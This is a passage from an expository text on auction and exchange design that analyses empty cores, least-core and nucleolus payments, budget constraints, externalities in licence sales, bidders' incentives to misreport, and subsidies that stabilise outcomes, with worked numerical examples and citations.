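|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | – | – |

The core of these markets can therefore be empty in practice, especially with five buyers and ten sellers, where it was empty in half of the solved markets. Ignoring large coalitions does not always produce a stable outcome. When coalitions were limited to five members, the algorithm solved seven of these eight markets, and three of them still had no stable outcome. With a limit of three, it solved 41 of the 48 fishing markets and found a stable outcome in all 41.

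In markets where even small groups block every outcome, the organiser needs an ε above zero. Bichler and Waldherr's program allows this, but their experiments did not measure how large ε would have to be, so it is unclear whether the groups in these markets could gain a lot by leaving or only a trivial amount.

### The cost of hiding budgets in bids

Ordinary package bids do not include a budget. A buyer who has one must choose between bidding no more than the budget and bidding the full value and hoping the final payment will be affordable.

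Capping bids at buyers' budgets can give items to the wrong buyers. In one of Bichler and Waldherr's examples, items A and B have separate sellers, and two buyers each want one item. The first buyer has a budget of 4 and values A at 4 and B at 10. The second has a budget of 3 and values A at 2 and B at 3. The first buyer can bid only 4 for either item, so the capped bids have the highest total, 4 + 3 = 7, when the first buyer gets A and the second gets B. Swapping the items would create a total value of 10 + 2 = 12. The capped allocation is also unstable, because the first buyer can offer the seller of B more than the second buyer's budget of 3.

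Capping the bids changed the allocation in 21 of 24 simulated airport markets. The paper's text gives the average loss in total value as 8.09%, but its table gives 9.31%, which is more plausible because it matches the average of the results for the three market sizes. In 32 fishing markets, the text and the table both give an average loss of 32.17%, although the results for the four market sizes average 31.7%. The fishing comparison uses outcomes that are stable against coalitions of up to three members, so it does not measure the loss relative to the best core outcome.

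When buyers bid their full values, the resulting payments exceeded at least one buyer's budget in 16 of the 24 airport markets and 17 of the 32 fishing markets.

The size of these losses depends on the budgets Bichler and Waldherr assumed. For the fishing markets, they set each budget at the value of the shares the buyer originally requested, and then increased the requested quantities by 30% to 100%. Buyers who capped their bids could therefore ask for much less than they wanted. The losses would probably be smaller with looser budgets.

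Even so, the organiser has good reason to let buyers report values and budgets separately, as Google's auction for television advertising did. Without both numbers, the organiser cannot tell a buyer who values a package at 3 from one who values it at 10 but has only 3 to spend, and may choose payments that look stable only because the bids don't reflect buyers' full values.

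## When bidders care who else wins

When bidders care who else wins, a coalition may not know what it can earn, because that depends on what everyone outside it does. Lamy, in *Buyer Substitutability with Allocative Externalities*, reports that before Germany's auction of third-generation mobile licences, a major investment bank estimated each licence to be worth €14.75 billion in a market with six firms, €15.88 billion with five and €17.6 billion with four.

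An allocative externality occurs when someone's payoff depends on what other people receive. The identity of the winners can matter as much as their number. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) describes the takeover battle for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food group BSN proposed handing control to Nestlé, a powerful rival, because BSN's boss feared the other contender, Italy's Agnelli group, even more.

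Externalities do not always empty the core. In Lamy's model, the number of licences sold affects only the firms that hold one, and a firm without a licence gets zero. A coalition that includes the seller can therefore choose the whole allocation and knows what it will earn, so the proof for one seller still works and the winners can pay their full bids. The organiser only has to accept bids that depend on the whole allocation, such as one price for a licence in a market of four firms and a lower price in a market of six. The core can become empty when a sale harms firms that buy nothing.

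### An entrant and two incumbents

*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes a sale that could bring a new competitor into a market with two incumbents. Suppose a government is selling one licence. The entrant values it at 6, but its entry would cost each incumbent 4. The incumbents have no use for the licence themselves.

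If we count the present situation as zero for everyone, selling to the entrant changes the total payoff by 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. The best allocation is therefore not to sell, and V(*N*) = 0.

An ordinary auction would probably sell the licence anyway, because neither incumbent would pay more than 4 to keep the entrant out, and the entrant would pay up to 6. Together, the incumbents would lose 8 if the entrant won, but they could outbid it only by sharing the cost.

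If the entrant valued the licence at only 3, either incumbent could afford to outbid it, but each would prefer the other to pay. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that at least one firm would then sometimes stay away from the auction. *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested auctions in which one bidder's win affects two others. Free riding was less common when that win would hurt the other two than coordination failure was when it would help them. This suggests that bidders react more strongly to a possible loss than to a possible gain.

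### What a coalition expects from outsiders

A coalition of the two incumbents loses 8 if the government sells to the entrant and nothing otherwise. A single number V(*S*) cannot describe both outcomes. In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the partition function to handle such situations. It gives a coalition a separate value for each way the outsiders might group themselves.

To define a core, we have to assume how the outsiders will behave. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, set out the main possibilities, which have these effects in the example:

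| Assumption about outsiders | Value of one incumbent alone | Value of both incumbents together |
|---|---|---|
| They do whatever is worst for the coalition | −4 | −8 |
| They merge into one group | −4 | −8 |
| They split into single participants | 0 | 0 |
| They do whatever is best for the coalition | 0 | 0 |

We can also assume that outsiders stay in their existing groups, which is the same as assuming that they merge if everyone starts in one group. All other coalitions in the example have the same value under every assumption. Each contains the government or the entrant, and a sale needs both, so the outsiders can't make a sale however they group themselves.

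The more a coalition expects to get by leaving, the harder it is to satisfy. Abe and Funaki note that the core is therefore largest under the pessimistic assumption in the first row and smallest under the optimistic one in the last. The choice of assumption can also determine whether the core is empty. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) analyses a game between firms whose core is never empty if outsiders split up, but is empty if outsiders merge and there are enough firms.

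Some assumptions about what outsiders do when a coalition blocks are inconsistent. Graziano, Meo and Yannelis (2021), in *Core and Stable Sets of Exchange Economies with Externalities*, study a core in which outsiders keep what the proposed allocation gave them. In their three-person example, persons 1 and 3 can divide person 2's share of the only good between themselves, and so block any allocation that gives person 2 some of it. Person 1 benefits when person 2 consumes the good, and still counts this benefit after taking the share away. The core is empty partly because the coalitions count the same goods twice.

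In the licence sale, the pessimistic assumption is realistic. The government and the entrant can gain 6 by trading, so if the incumbents leave, they should expect a sale even if nobody wants to hurt them. In *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games*, Bloch and van den Nouweland argue for pessimism more generally, because it is the only rule that guarantees that two separate coalitions are never worth more than the two combined. If we assume instead that the outsiders split up, the incumbents are worth 0 and the government and entrant together are worth 6. But the two coalitions cannot both get these amounts, because the sale that creates the 6 costs the incumbents 8.

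Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let coalitions assign probabilities to what outsiders might do. If the incumbents think a sale has a 50% chance, their joint value is −4. The paper gives conditions under which the core is non-empty, but only for games in which all participants are interchangeable, which a seller and its bidders are not.

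### Why no payments are stable

If the government does not sell, the four payoffs add up to zero. Three coalitions then make demands that cannot all be met:

- The government and the entrant can trade, so they must get at least 6 together.
- The three bidders can refuse to deal with the government, so they must get at least 0 together. That leaves at most 0 for the government.
- The government and the incumbents can refuse to deal with the entrant, so they must also get at least 0 together. That leaves at most 0 for the entrant.

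The government and the entrant therefore need 6 but can get at most 0. Selling the licence doesn't give a core outcome either, because everyone together could gain 2 by cancelling the sale. So the core is empty, whatever we assume about outsiders.

To see the instability, suppose each incumbent pays the government 3 not to sell. The incumbents could instead pay the entrant 1 each to withdraw and pay the government nothing. The entrant would gain 2 and each incumbent would save 2. But the government could then offer the entrant the licence for 3, which would leave both better off than under the bidders' deal. The incumbents would lose 4 each, so they would pay the government 3 each to cancel the sale, and the cycle would start again.

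Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 1996 that, with one item for sale, even the pessimistic core is empty unless some buyer values the item at at least twice the total harm that buying it would cause. In the example, the entrant would have to value the licence at 16 or more. The incumbents would pay the government up to 8 not to sell, so the price must be at least 8. They would also pay the entrant up to 8 not to buy, so the entrant must have at least 8 left after paying the price. If the entrant's value is between 8 and 16, selling is the best allocation, but the core is empty.

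The result assumes that the seller cannot force a buyer to take the item. If the seller could, bidders could not protect themselves by refusing to deal.

### Ruling out refusals to pay

Jeong (2020), in *On the core of auctions with externalities*, responds to the problem by distinguishing coalitions that block an outcome by paying the seller more from those that block it by refusing to pay. Jeong argues that refusals are unlikely in high-stakes auctions, where bidders care about their reputation, and that legal action can prevent them otherwise. Offers to pay more are a greater concern because they give the seller and the bidders a legitimate complaint, which Jeong calls justified envy. If bidders cannot refuse to pay, the core is non-empty.

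In the example, this removes the three bidders' joint demand. The government and the incumbents can still exclude the entrant, so the entrant gets nothing and the government must get at least 6. The incumbents can pay 3 each. The entrant has no legitimate complaint, because it would not pay more than the 6 the government already receives.

The incumbents can pay different amounts. Each must pay at least 2, because the government, the entrant and the other incumbent could together gain 6 − 4 = 2 from selling to the entrant. Neither will pay more than the 4 that entry would cost it. The government's revenue can be anything from 6 to 8. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a seller can collect the maximum by threatening to sell to the entrant if either incumbent stays away.

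VCG payments would be lower. Without one incumbent, the others could gain 2 by selling the licence, so each incumbent pays 2 and the government collects only 4. The government and the entrant could then both do better by trading the licence at a price between 4 and 6. As in the auction with two small bidders and a large one, VCG revenue is too low for the outcome to be in the core.

Both methods charge firms that win nothing. In *Multidimensional Second-Price (MSP) and English Auctions* (2020), Jeong proposes an auction that never charges losers and leaves no pair of participants with a reason to deviate. That auction would not keep the licence unsold here, because a single incumbent would pay at most 4, so the government and the entrant would still want to trade.

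Another way to restrict deviations is to ban payments between bidders, as Ranger does in a model that Jehiel and Moldovanu describe. The entrant then has nothing to gain by joining a refusal, because the incumbents cannot reward it. The ban works here because a bidder who agrees not to buy makes no purchase, so there is no price in which to hide a payment. It would not help in the three-seller exchange, where prices could replace side payments.

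### Paying the entrant to stay out

If the organiser recognises every coalition's demand, it can reduce them all by ε instead. The government and the entrant must then get at least 6 − ε together, and each can get at most ε. This gives

6 − ε ≤ 2ε, or ε ≥ 2.

In the least core, the incumbents pay 4 between them. The government gets 2, and the entrant gets 2 for staying out of the market. The nucleolus splits the incumbents' payment equally, so each pays 2.

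| Payment rule, with no sale | Government | Entrant | Each incumbent | Excess of government and entrant | Excess of government and incumbents | Excess of the three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No refusals, lowest revenue | 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Nucleolus | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The incumbents receive negative payoffs, which cannot happen in the least core of an ordinary exchange because adding a participant there never lowers a coalition's value. Here, the coalition of the government and the entrant is worth 6, but adding one incumbent lowers its value to 2 and adding both lowers it to 0, because the value then includes the incumbents' losses.

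The assumption about outsiders affects these payments even though the core is empty under every such assumption. If the incumbents expect the outsiders to split up, they demand at least 0 together, which conflicts with the 6 demanded by the government and the entrant. The smallest ε rises to 3, and the incumbents pay 3 between them instead of 4, which is still worse than the zero they could supposedly get alone. If the organiser also insists on individual rationality, everyone must get exactly zero, and the government and the entrant get 6 less than they demand. An organiser who uses the least core or the nucleolus should therefore announce the assumption about outsiders before the auction.

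### Which result a regulator could defend

A regulator should first check that keeping the entrant out is the best outcome. V(*N*) = 0 counts the government's revenue and the firms' profits, but not the benefits of competition to consumers. Jehiel and Moldovanu warn that firms may bid high because they expect to profit at consumers' expense, so an auction can raise a lot of revenue and still have a poor result for the public. Their 1996 paper gives a similar explanation for sleeping patents, which firms buy to keep an invention away from a competitor and then never use.

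If entry is worth more than 2 to consumers, selling the licence is the best choice. Suppose entry is worth 3 and the government counts this as part of its own payoff. The incumbents would pay up to 8 to prevent the sale, so the price plus 3 must be at least 8. If bidders cannot refuse to deal, the entrant can buy the licence for any price from 5 to 6, and the incumbents pay nothing. This outcome is much easier to defend than charging incumbents for protection from competition.

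If the benefit to consumers is below 2, perhaps because they already have plenty of choice, the regulator could defend Jeong's result. It can show the entrant that the government turned down no better offer, and each incumbent that it paid less than it would have lost from entry. The nucleolus is harder to defend, because the regulator would be making incumbents pay a competitor not to compete, which competition law would normally forbid them to do privately. The government would also get only 2, although the entrant was willing to pay 6.

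But Jeong's result depends heavily on enforcement. If the three bidders can agree to refuse, they have 6 to gain, compared with 2 under the nucleolus. Competition law can help by banning the payment that would persuade the entrant to withdraw, but it does not always apply. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe South Korea's purchase of a high-speed rail system, for which Germany's Siemens competed with the Anglo-French company GEC-Alsthom. The French and German governments encouraged the two companies to bid together, and the companies refused. But a buyer in that position cannot count on the bidders' home governments to stop them from cooperating.

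A deposit can stop bidders from withdrawing after they register, but not from staying away. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that a firm can commit to staying out by letting the deposit deadline pass. In the example, an incumbent would not gain from staying out. The other incumbent would pay at most 4, so the government would sell to the entrant, and the absent firm would lose 4 instead of paying 3.

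If the entrant valued the licence at only 3, an incumbent could gain by staying away, because the other incumbent would be willing to outbid the entrant on its own. The government could not credibly threaten to sell to the entrant anyway, since it would be turning down a higher offer. A telecoms regulator might still collect the money through a fee on the incumbents' existing licences, whether or not they take part in the auction. A private patent owner cannot impose such a fee on firms that stay away.

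The incumbents also need to know that the government will not take their money and sell to the entrant a year later. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's resale model, owners cannot commit to their future actions, and the same firm ends up using the item no matter who owns it first. That firm may not be the one that would create the most value. A regulator who charges incumbents for leaving a licence unsold therefore has to make a binding promise about how long it will stay unsold.

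## What bidders gain by misreporting

Every payment rule so far treats bids as true values, so it can only guarantee stability with respect to the bids. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, distinguish between the core calculated from bids and the core calculated from true values. The two can differ whenever bidders have a reason to misreport, and several bidders in the three-seller exchange have such a reason.

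### A losing bid that pays

Suppose seller 1 registers a buyer under a false name and bids 11 for A and C. The AB buyer's bid of 12 still wins, so the same trade goes ahead. But seller 1, seller 3 and the false buyer now appear to be worth 11 together. Adding up the constraints for the groups worth 12, 11 and 8 gives

24 − *b* ≥ 31 − 3ε,

where *b* is again the buyers' total payoff. The smallest ε rises from 2 to 7/3, and the payoffs of sellers 1, 2 and 3 change from 6, 4 and 2 to 19/3, 10/3 and 7/3. Seller 1 gains 1/3, seller 3 gains the same amount without doing anything, and seller 2 loses 2/3.

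A losing bid affects payments because it changes what a coalition appears able to earn by leaving. In the least core, the BC buyer's group gets exactly 8 − ε and seller 1 gets the rest of the 12, or 4 + ε. The false bid raises ε without changing the 12 or the 8, so seller 1's payoff rises. Under the VCG rule, seller 1's payoff would be 4 with or without the false bid.

Seller 1 would not gain by asking more for item A. If it claimed a reserve value of 1, each trade that includes A would appear to be worth 1 less. ε would stay at 2 and seller 1's payoff, calculated from its bid, would fall to 5, so it would still receive 5 + 1 = 6.

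The false bid is risky because it might win. Suppose the AB buyer bids only 10.50. Seller 1 would get 5 by bidding honestly. With the false bid, the false buyer wins A and C and pays 11, of which seller 1 gets back 5.50. Seller 1 therefore loses 5.50, which is 10.50 worse than if it had bid honestly, and owns two items it does not value. If the AB buyer will bid either 12 or 10.50, the false bid is worthwhile only if seller 1 is at least 97% sure of the higher bid. The false bid is much safer if seller 1 can resell the items. If it could sell both to the AC buyer for 10, it would end up with 4.50 and would need to be only 60% sure of the higher bid.

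### Bids on unwanted packages

Other participants can gain more than seller 1. The table uses the nucleolus where the least core contains more than one solution, and assumes that everyone else bids honestly.

| Misreport | ε | Payoffs of sellers 1, 2 and 3 | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6, 4, 2 | – |
| Seller 1 adds a false bid of 11 for A and C | 2.33 | 6.33, 3.33, 2.33 | 0.33 |
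| Seller 3 adds false bids of 11 for A and C and 11 for B and C | 3.33 | 4.33, 4.33, 3.33 | 1.33 |
| AB buyer bids 10.50 instead of 12 | 2.5 | 5, 3, 2.5 | 1.50 |
| AB buyer bids 12, but adds bids of 11.50 for A and C and for B and C | 3.17 | 3.67, 2.67, 3.17 | 2.50 |
| A newcomer who wants nothing bids 11 for A and C or for B and C | 3.33 | 4.33, 4.33, 2.83 | 0.50 |

In every row, ε is also the largest excess at the true values, so each of these misreports makes the outcome less stable.

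The least core charges the AB buyer its full bid of 12, so the buyer has a reason to bid less. Bidding just above 10 would gain it almost its VCG payoff of 2. It gains even more by adding bids for packages it does not want. These bids make it look like a useful partner for seller 3, so it can claim a share of the gains, and it pays only 9.50 for A and B although the AC buyer offered 10 for A and C. In a non-empty core, no buyer can pay less than its VCG payment, which is 10 for the AB buyer.

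These extra bids are risky too. If somebody bid 0.60 for item B alone, the highest total would come from selling B to that bidder and A and C to the AB buyer, who has no use for C.

The newcomer is the most troubling case, because the organiser would be paying somebody who has nothing to sell and does not want to buy. The organiser can prevent this with a rule that bidders who don't trade neither pay nor receive anything, but the rule makes seller 1's false bid more profitable. With the rule, sellers 1 and 2 would get 7 and 5 if everyone bid honestly, and 7.50 and 4.50 after the false bid of 11, so seller 1 would gain 0.50 instead of the 0.33 without it.

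### Two limits on the gain

Karaca and colleagues prove two limits on what bidders can achieve by misreporting under least-core payments. Their proofs are for an electricity auction, but the arguments also work for an exchange. Both limits use ε̄, the highest value ε could take under any bids the organiser allows.

The first limit applies to groups that coordinate their bids, including a single participant using several false names. Such a group's total payoff is at most ε̄ more than it would get by reporting honestly as one participant in a VCG auction. As shown earlier, the reported payoff of any group *S* in the least core is at most V(*N*) − V(*N* without *S*) + ε.

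The group's true payoff is its reported payoff plus the true value of what it wins, minus the value it reported for those items. This is at most ε more than the true payoff a single bidder would get under the VCG rule by submitting the group's bids. That bidder cannot do better than by bidding honestly, so the group's true payoff is at most ε more than the bidder's VCG payoff from honest bids.

Seller 1's false bid reaches this limit. Seller 1 and its false buyer would get 12 − 8 = 4 as one VCG participant, and adding 7/3 gives the 19/3 that seller 1 receives. When ε̄ is zero, the limit is the one Day and Milgrom found for false names in auctions with one seller.

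The second limit applies to one participant whose bids are all in its own name. The gain from misreporting is at most

VCG payoff after an honest bid − actual payoff after an honest bid + ε̄.

Least-core payments are never more than ε̄ below VCG payments, so a bidder that misreports can get at most its honest VCG payoff plus ε̄. Its gain from misreporting is therefore at most that amount minus the payoff it would have received by bidding honestly. When ε̄ is zero, this is Day and Raghavan's result for core payments.

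Suppose the organiser of the three-seller exchange accepts only bids for pairs of items and no bid above 12. Giving each seller a third of V(*N*) would leave no trading group short by more than V(*N*)/3, which is at most 4, so ε̄ is 4. The AB buyer's gain is then at most 2 − 0 + 4 = 6, a limit far above the 2.50 in the table. Seller 3's total payoff is at most 0 + 4 = 4 whatever false names it uses, which is 2 more than it gets by bidding honestly. It could come close to this limit with two false bids just below 12.

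The limits are useful only if the organiser caps bids or knows roughly how high they can go. Doubling every bid doubles ε, so without a cap there is no finite ε̄.

### Two areas that exaggerate

Karaca and colleagues tested a group manipulation in their example with three electricity areas. Areas 1 and 2 both bid five times their true values, while area 3 bid honestly.

| Total true payoff of areas 1 and 2 | VCG rule | Least-core rule |
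|---|---|---|
| Honest bids | 0.622 | 0.872 |
| Bids of five times their values | 1.679 | 0.996 |
| Gain | 1.057 | 0.124 |

The exaggerated bids make the organiser switch to reserving capacity only on the line between areas 1 and 2. This plan is worth 0.996 and is the one these two areas would choose by themselves. Under the VCG rule, the organiser also pays the two areas a total of 0.683, which turns its profit of 0.373 into a loss. Under the least-core rule, payments must balance and area 3 pays nothing, so the two areas can share only the 0.996.

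Misreporting for this smaller gain still does harm. The total value falls from 1.101 to 0.996, and area 3 loses its entire payoff of 0.230. The exaggerated bids also make the core appear non-empty, so the organiser would calculate an ε of zero and announce a fully stable result. At the true values, area 3 could earn 0.822 with area 1 or 0.758 with area 2. Because area 3 gets nothing, the payoffs of these two pairs add up to 0.996, so at least one pair gets 0.292 or more below what it could earn together. With honest bids, no pair falls short by more than 0.124.

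Areas 1 and 2 would get 1.101 as a single VCG participant. With Karaca and colleagues' estimate of 0.159 for ε̄, the first limit on their total payoff is 1.260. They got 0.996 in the test, well below that limit, but other false bids might do better. The estimate comes from random draws that do not cover bids as high as those in the test. The draws for line-use coefficients stopped at 3, while multiplying Area 1's bid by five raises its highest such coefficient to 9.44. If all three areas multiplied their bids by five, ε would be 0.62.

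### Why honest bidding and the core conflict

Goeree and Lien prove a stronger result for the case where the core is non-empty. They study auctions with one seller in which each bidder knows its own values but has only a general idea of the other bidders'. Any such auction that always ends in the core of the true values when everyone bids strategically must give everyone exactly their VCG payoffs. If VCG payoffs can fall outside the core, no auction can meet this condition.

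A bidder's payoff in the core is never above its VCG payoff. But when values are independent, any auction that always chooses the best allocation and gives nothing to a bidder with no value for the items must give each bidder its VCG payoff on average. Since the core payoff is never higher and the averages are equal, the two payoffs must be the same almost everywhere.

Goeree and Lien also calculate how bidders would respond to core payments near the VCG payments. Two small bidders each want one item and have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A large bidder wants both items and has a value between 0 and 2. The large bidder bids honestly, but each small bidder subtracts a fixed amount α from its value, because it would prefer the other to pay more of what it takes to beat the large bidder. The best α is half of the other small bidder's average bid, which gives

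α = (1 − α)²/4,

or about 0.17. Bidders with values below α bid zero. Compared with the VCG auction, total value is 98% as high and revenue is 91% as high. The average distance from the true core is 126% of the VCG figure, so in this example the rule designed to select the core ends up further from it. Goeree and Lien note that the result can reverse if the small bidders' values are strongly correlated.

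The proof does not carry over to an empty core, because least-core payoffs can exceed VCG payoffs, as the sellers' do in the original exchange. A simpler argument still rules out an auction that always reaches the least core of the true values. Suppose everyone knows the exchange except for the AB buyer's value, which lies between 10 and 18. In the true least core, this buyer always pays its full value. A buyer with a value of 12 could then bid as it would with a value of 11, get A and B for 11, and keep 1.

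With one seller, honest bidding is compatible with core outcomes if all goods are substitutes. Rostek and Yoder show that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary when participants both buy and sell, and that honest bidding can be compatible with core outcomes even when some or all bidders see the goods as complements. This result also covers only markets with a non-empty core.

### When the organiser already knows something

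Prasad and colleagues found a way around the impossibility for auctions with one seller that works if the organiser knows something about bidders' values before the auction. They start from an auction that replaces a bidder in the calculation with the weakest version of that bidder consistent with what the organiser knows, whereas the VCG rule leaves the bidder out.

In the earlier auction with two small bidders offering 8 each and a large bidder offering 10, VCG payments of 2 each were too low for the core. Suppose the organiser knows that each small bidder values an item at 5 or more. If the first small bidder's value were 5, the best total would be 5 + 8 = 13, and subtracting the other's 8 gives the first bidder a price of 5. A small bidder cannot change this price by changing its own bid, so honest bidding is best, and two payments of 5 are in the core. If the organiser knew only that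 the values were at least 4, the prices would total 8, less than the large bidder's 10, and the impossibility would still hold.

Even when these prices are too low for the core, they can reduce the incentive to misreport. In an example from Prasad and colleagues, three winners have VCG payments of 10 each, and core payments must total at least 41. Under the usual minimum-revenue rule, the winners' maximum gains from misreporting add up to 11. If the organiser knows that the second winner's value is at least 17 and the third's is at least 15, payments of 11, 17 and 15 are in the core. Only the first winner can then gain by misreporting, and by at most 1.

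In simulated auctions, prior knowledge rarely moved the prices from outside the core to inside it. This happened in 2.00% of auctions when the organiser knew one fact about each bidder's values, and in 4.18% when it knew 16 facts. The method assumes that everything the organiser believes about bidders is correct.

The theorem cannot help when the core is empty, because there are no core prices to reach. Knowing bidders' values could still remove some incentives to misreport. If the organiser of the three-seller exchange knew that the AB buyer valued its package at 12, it could charge 12 whatever the buyer bid. But the sellers' payoffs would still rise and fall with ε, and therefore with other people's losing bids.

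### Honest bidding without a deficit

In exchanges, no rule can in general always choose the best allocation while also making honest bidding an equilibrium, leaving everyone willing to take part and avoiding a deficit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite identified this problem in 1983 for one buyer and one seller. *Games and Meta-Games* (Lubin, 2015) gives it as the reason for accepting some misreporting in combinatorial exchanges.

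An empty core can remove the deficit. In *Efficient Combinatorial Exchanges*, Matsushima (2011) considers a marginal core, in which only coalitions of all but one participant can block. If the organiser owns none of the items, the marginal core is non-empty exactly when the average sum of VCG payoffs is at least the average V(*N*), where both averages are taken over participants' possible values. Matsushima proves that when the marginal core is non-empty, an organiser who insists on the other three requirements must expect a deficit. The proof assumes that values are independent and that each participant might value its own holdings so highly that the best allocation always leaves it with them.

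If the marginal core is empty, the organiser can avoid a deficit. It is empty in the three-seller exchange at the stated values, since the VCG payoffs add up to 8 and V(*N*) is 12. An organiser who generally expected similar values could have honest bidding, the best allocation and no deficit, but not payments that satisfy every coalition. Choosing least-core payments would reduce the largest excess but give up honest bidding. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far the bids would be from the true values.

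### What is missing for the nucleolus

To work out what bidders gain by misreporting, we would need to know how they bid in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own bids. Most of this research covers auctions with one seller. Milgrom and Day (2007), in *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions*, show that a bidder who knows everyone else's bids can always do best by understating its values by a fixed amount. Beck and Ott (2014), in *Nash Equilibria of Sealed-Bid Combinatorial Auctions*, find that such full-information equilibria predict very little. Under core payments that bidders could not jointly improve on, almost any allocation can result, with any payments that leave nobody worse off.

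Beck and Ott's results assume that each payment lies between the VCG payment and the bid. The least core does not satisfy this assumption, as the AB buyer's payment of 9.50 shows, so their description of best replies does not apply to the least core.

*Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (Fritsch, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studies when a bidder can lower its payment by bidding more. Under the rule that picks the core payments nearest to VCG payments, this is impossible if every bidder wants a single known package and there are at most three winners. Without the single-package restriction, bidders can sometimes pay less for what they win by overbidding on a package they expect to lose. The AB buyer's extra bids have the same effect when the core is empty.

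An organiser also cannot choose a rule just because it has the smallest limit on gains. The Threshold rule that Parkes and colleagues recommended for exchanges minimises the largest possible gain from misreporting once all bids are known. But Lubin reports that the Small rule, which favours participants with small VCG payoffs, often did well when earlier work compared such rules in approximate equilibrium. For auctions with one seller, *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* compares 366 rules in 31 settings by computing equilibria, and finds rules that beat the one most used in practice on total value, incentives and revenue.

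No comparable study of the nucleolus appears to exist for auctions or exchanges. In a footnote, Lubin mentions the nucleolus and the smallest non-empty epsilon-core as possible targets when an exchange has an empty core, but analyses other rules. *A study of the nucleolus in the nested cost-sharing problem* takes a strategic perspective, but on cost sharing. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives one reason for caution, which is that the nucleolus is not reallocation-proof. This means a group can sometimes raise its members' total payoff by shifting value among its own subgroups.

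An organiser considering the nucleolus could first simulate the market, as is done for one-seller auctions, letting each participant search for its most profitable bids and repeating until the bids settle. The simulation should also let participants use false names and bid on packages they don't want, because the most profitable misreport in the three-seller exchange could not be made by shading winning bids alone.

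## Choosing between a relaxed core, a subsidy and fewer recognised deviations

When the core is empty, the organiser has three options. It can use the least core, which leaves some groups with a small incentive to leave. It can use outside money to remove that incentive. It can also disregard some groups because they are unlikely to form or because the law forbids their deals. Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, in *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, compare how much each approach has to change a game to make it stable.

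### The price of satisfying everyone

*Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) describes three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A $5 million machine can serve two hospitals, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. However the hospitals split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and would rather buy the cheaper machine. The mayor solves the problem by contributing $3 million, but $1.5 million would be enough. Each hospital would then pay $2.5 million, so no pair would pay more than the $5 million its own machine would cost.

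The cost of stability is the smallest outside payment that satisfies every coalition. It equals the minimum from the linear program that tests for an empty core, minus V(*N*). In the three-seller exchange, this is 15 − 12 = 3. The AB buyer still pays 12, and the sellers get 7, 5 and 3. The funder must withhold the outside payment if anyone leaves, a condition that *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) already includes. If seller 1 left with seller 3 and the AC buyer, the funder would pay nothing.

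If non-traders must receive nothing, seller 1 needs 10 and seller 2 needs 8, so the cost of stability doubles to 6. The same restriction raised the smallest ε from 2 to 3.

An organiser can start with least-core payments and add a subsidy later. A subsidy of 3 raises the sellers' payoffs of 6, 4 and 2 by 1 each, giving the stable payoffs of 7, 5 and 3. Starting from 6, 6 and 0 would require a subsidy of 4, because seller 2 already has more than the cheapest stable outcome requires. Meir and colleagues conjecture that least-core divisions are always among the cheapest to stabilise, and prove it for up to three participants.

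As a ratio, the cost is 15/12 = 1.25. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) relates this ratio to the gap between the best total with fractional groups and the best total with whole groups. The subsidy therefore replaces the 3 that the exchange loses because buyers cannot take half a package.

That loss can exceed the total value the market creates. A geometric pattern used by Bachrach and colleagues also works as an exchange. Seven sellers own one item each, and seven buyers each bid 12 for a different package of three items. Every item is in three packages, and any two packages share exactly one item, so only one trade can go ahead. Giving each group of a buyer and its three sellers a weight of one third shows that satisfying everyone takes 7 × 12/3 = 28. The exchange creates only 12, so the subsidy would have to be 16.

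Some markets have much tighter limits on the subsidy. Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, study farmers who share a delivery vehicle and report that, for such shared routes, the subsidy never has to exceed a third of the total cost.

### Who might fund it

The subsidy could plausibly come from someone who benefits from the trade without taking part, such as the mayor. Besson Niebles and colleagues suggest that local governments could support the farmers' association. Participants cannot fund a subsidy out of their gains without lowering their own payoffs. An equal tax on all participants would only recreate the per-member epsilon-core, which charges losing buyers. The tax would also have to apply to anyone who leaves, or participants could leave to avoid it.

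Governments sometimes subsidise exchanges. New South Wales offered A$15.5 million to support its 2017 exchange for fishing rights, the largest combinatorial exchange to date according to *Combinatorial Exchanges for Trading Fishery Access Rights*. The NSW Department of Primary Industries' *Review of the NSW Commercial Fisheries Exit Grant Proposal* lists more effective and transparent allocation of the subsidy as an advantage of such a market.

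UNSW BusinessThink's *Rights and fishes* reports that the organisers tried 22 scenarios in the last round to decide how to spend the subsidy. Their first priority was active fishers who were far short of the shares they needed. The market eliminated more than 95% of the shortage among fishers who needed a minimum holding to stay viable. The subsidy was meant to serve these policy goals, not to make the outcome stable in the core sense. A government that wants an exchange to succeed for such reasons might also pay to discourage private deals.

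Whether a subsidy of 3 is worth paying depends on who funds it. The total value would fall from 12 to 10 if the AC buyer's group left and traded, and to 8 if the BC buyer's group did. A private organiser would be paying 3 to prevent a loss of 2 or 4 that falls mostly on other people. For a government, the subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to sellers, so it would weigh that loss against the harm done by raising the tax.

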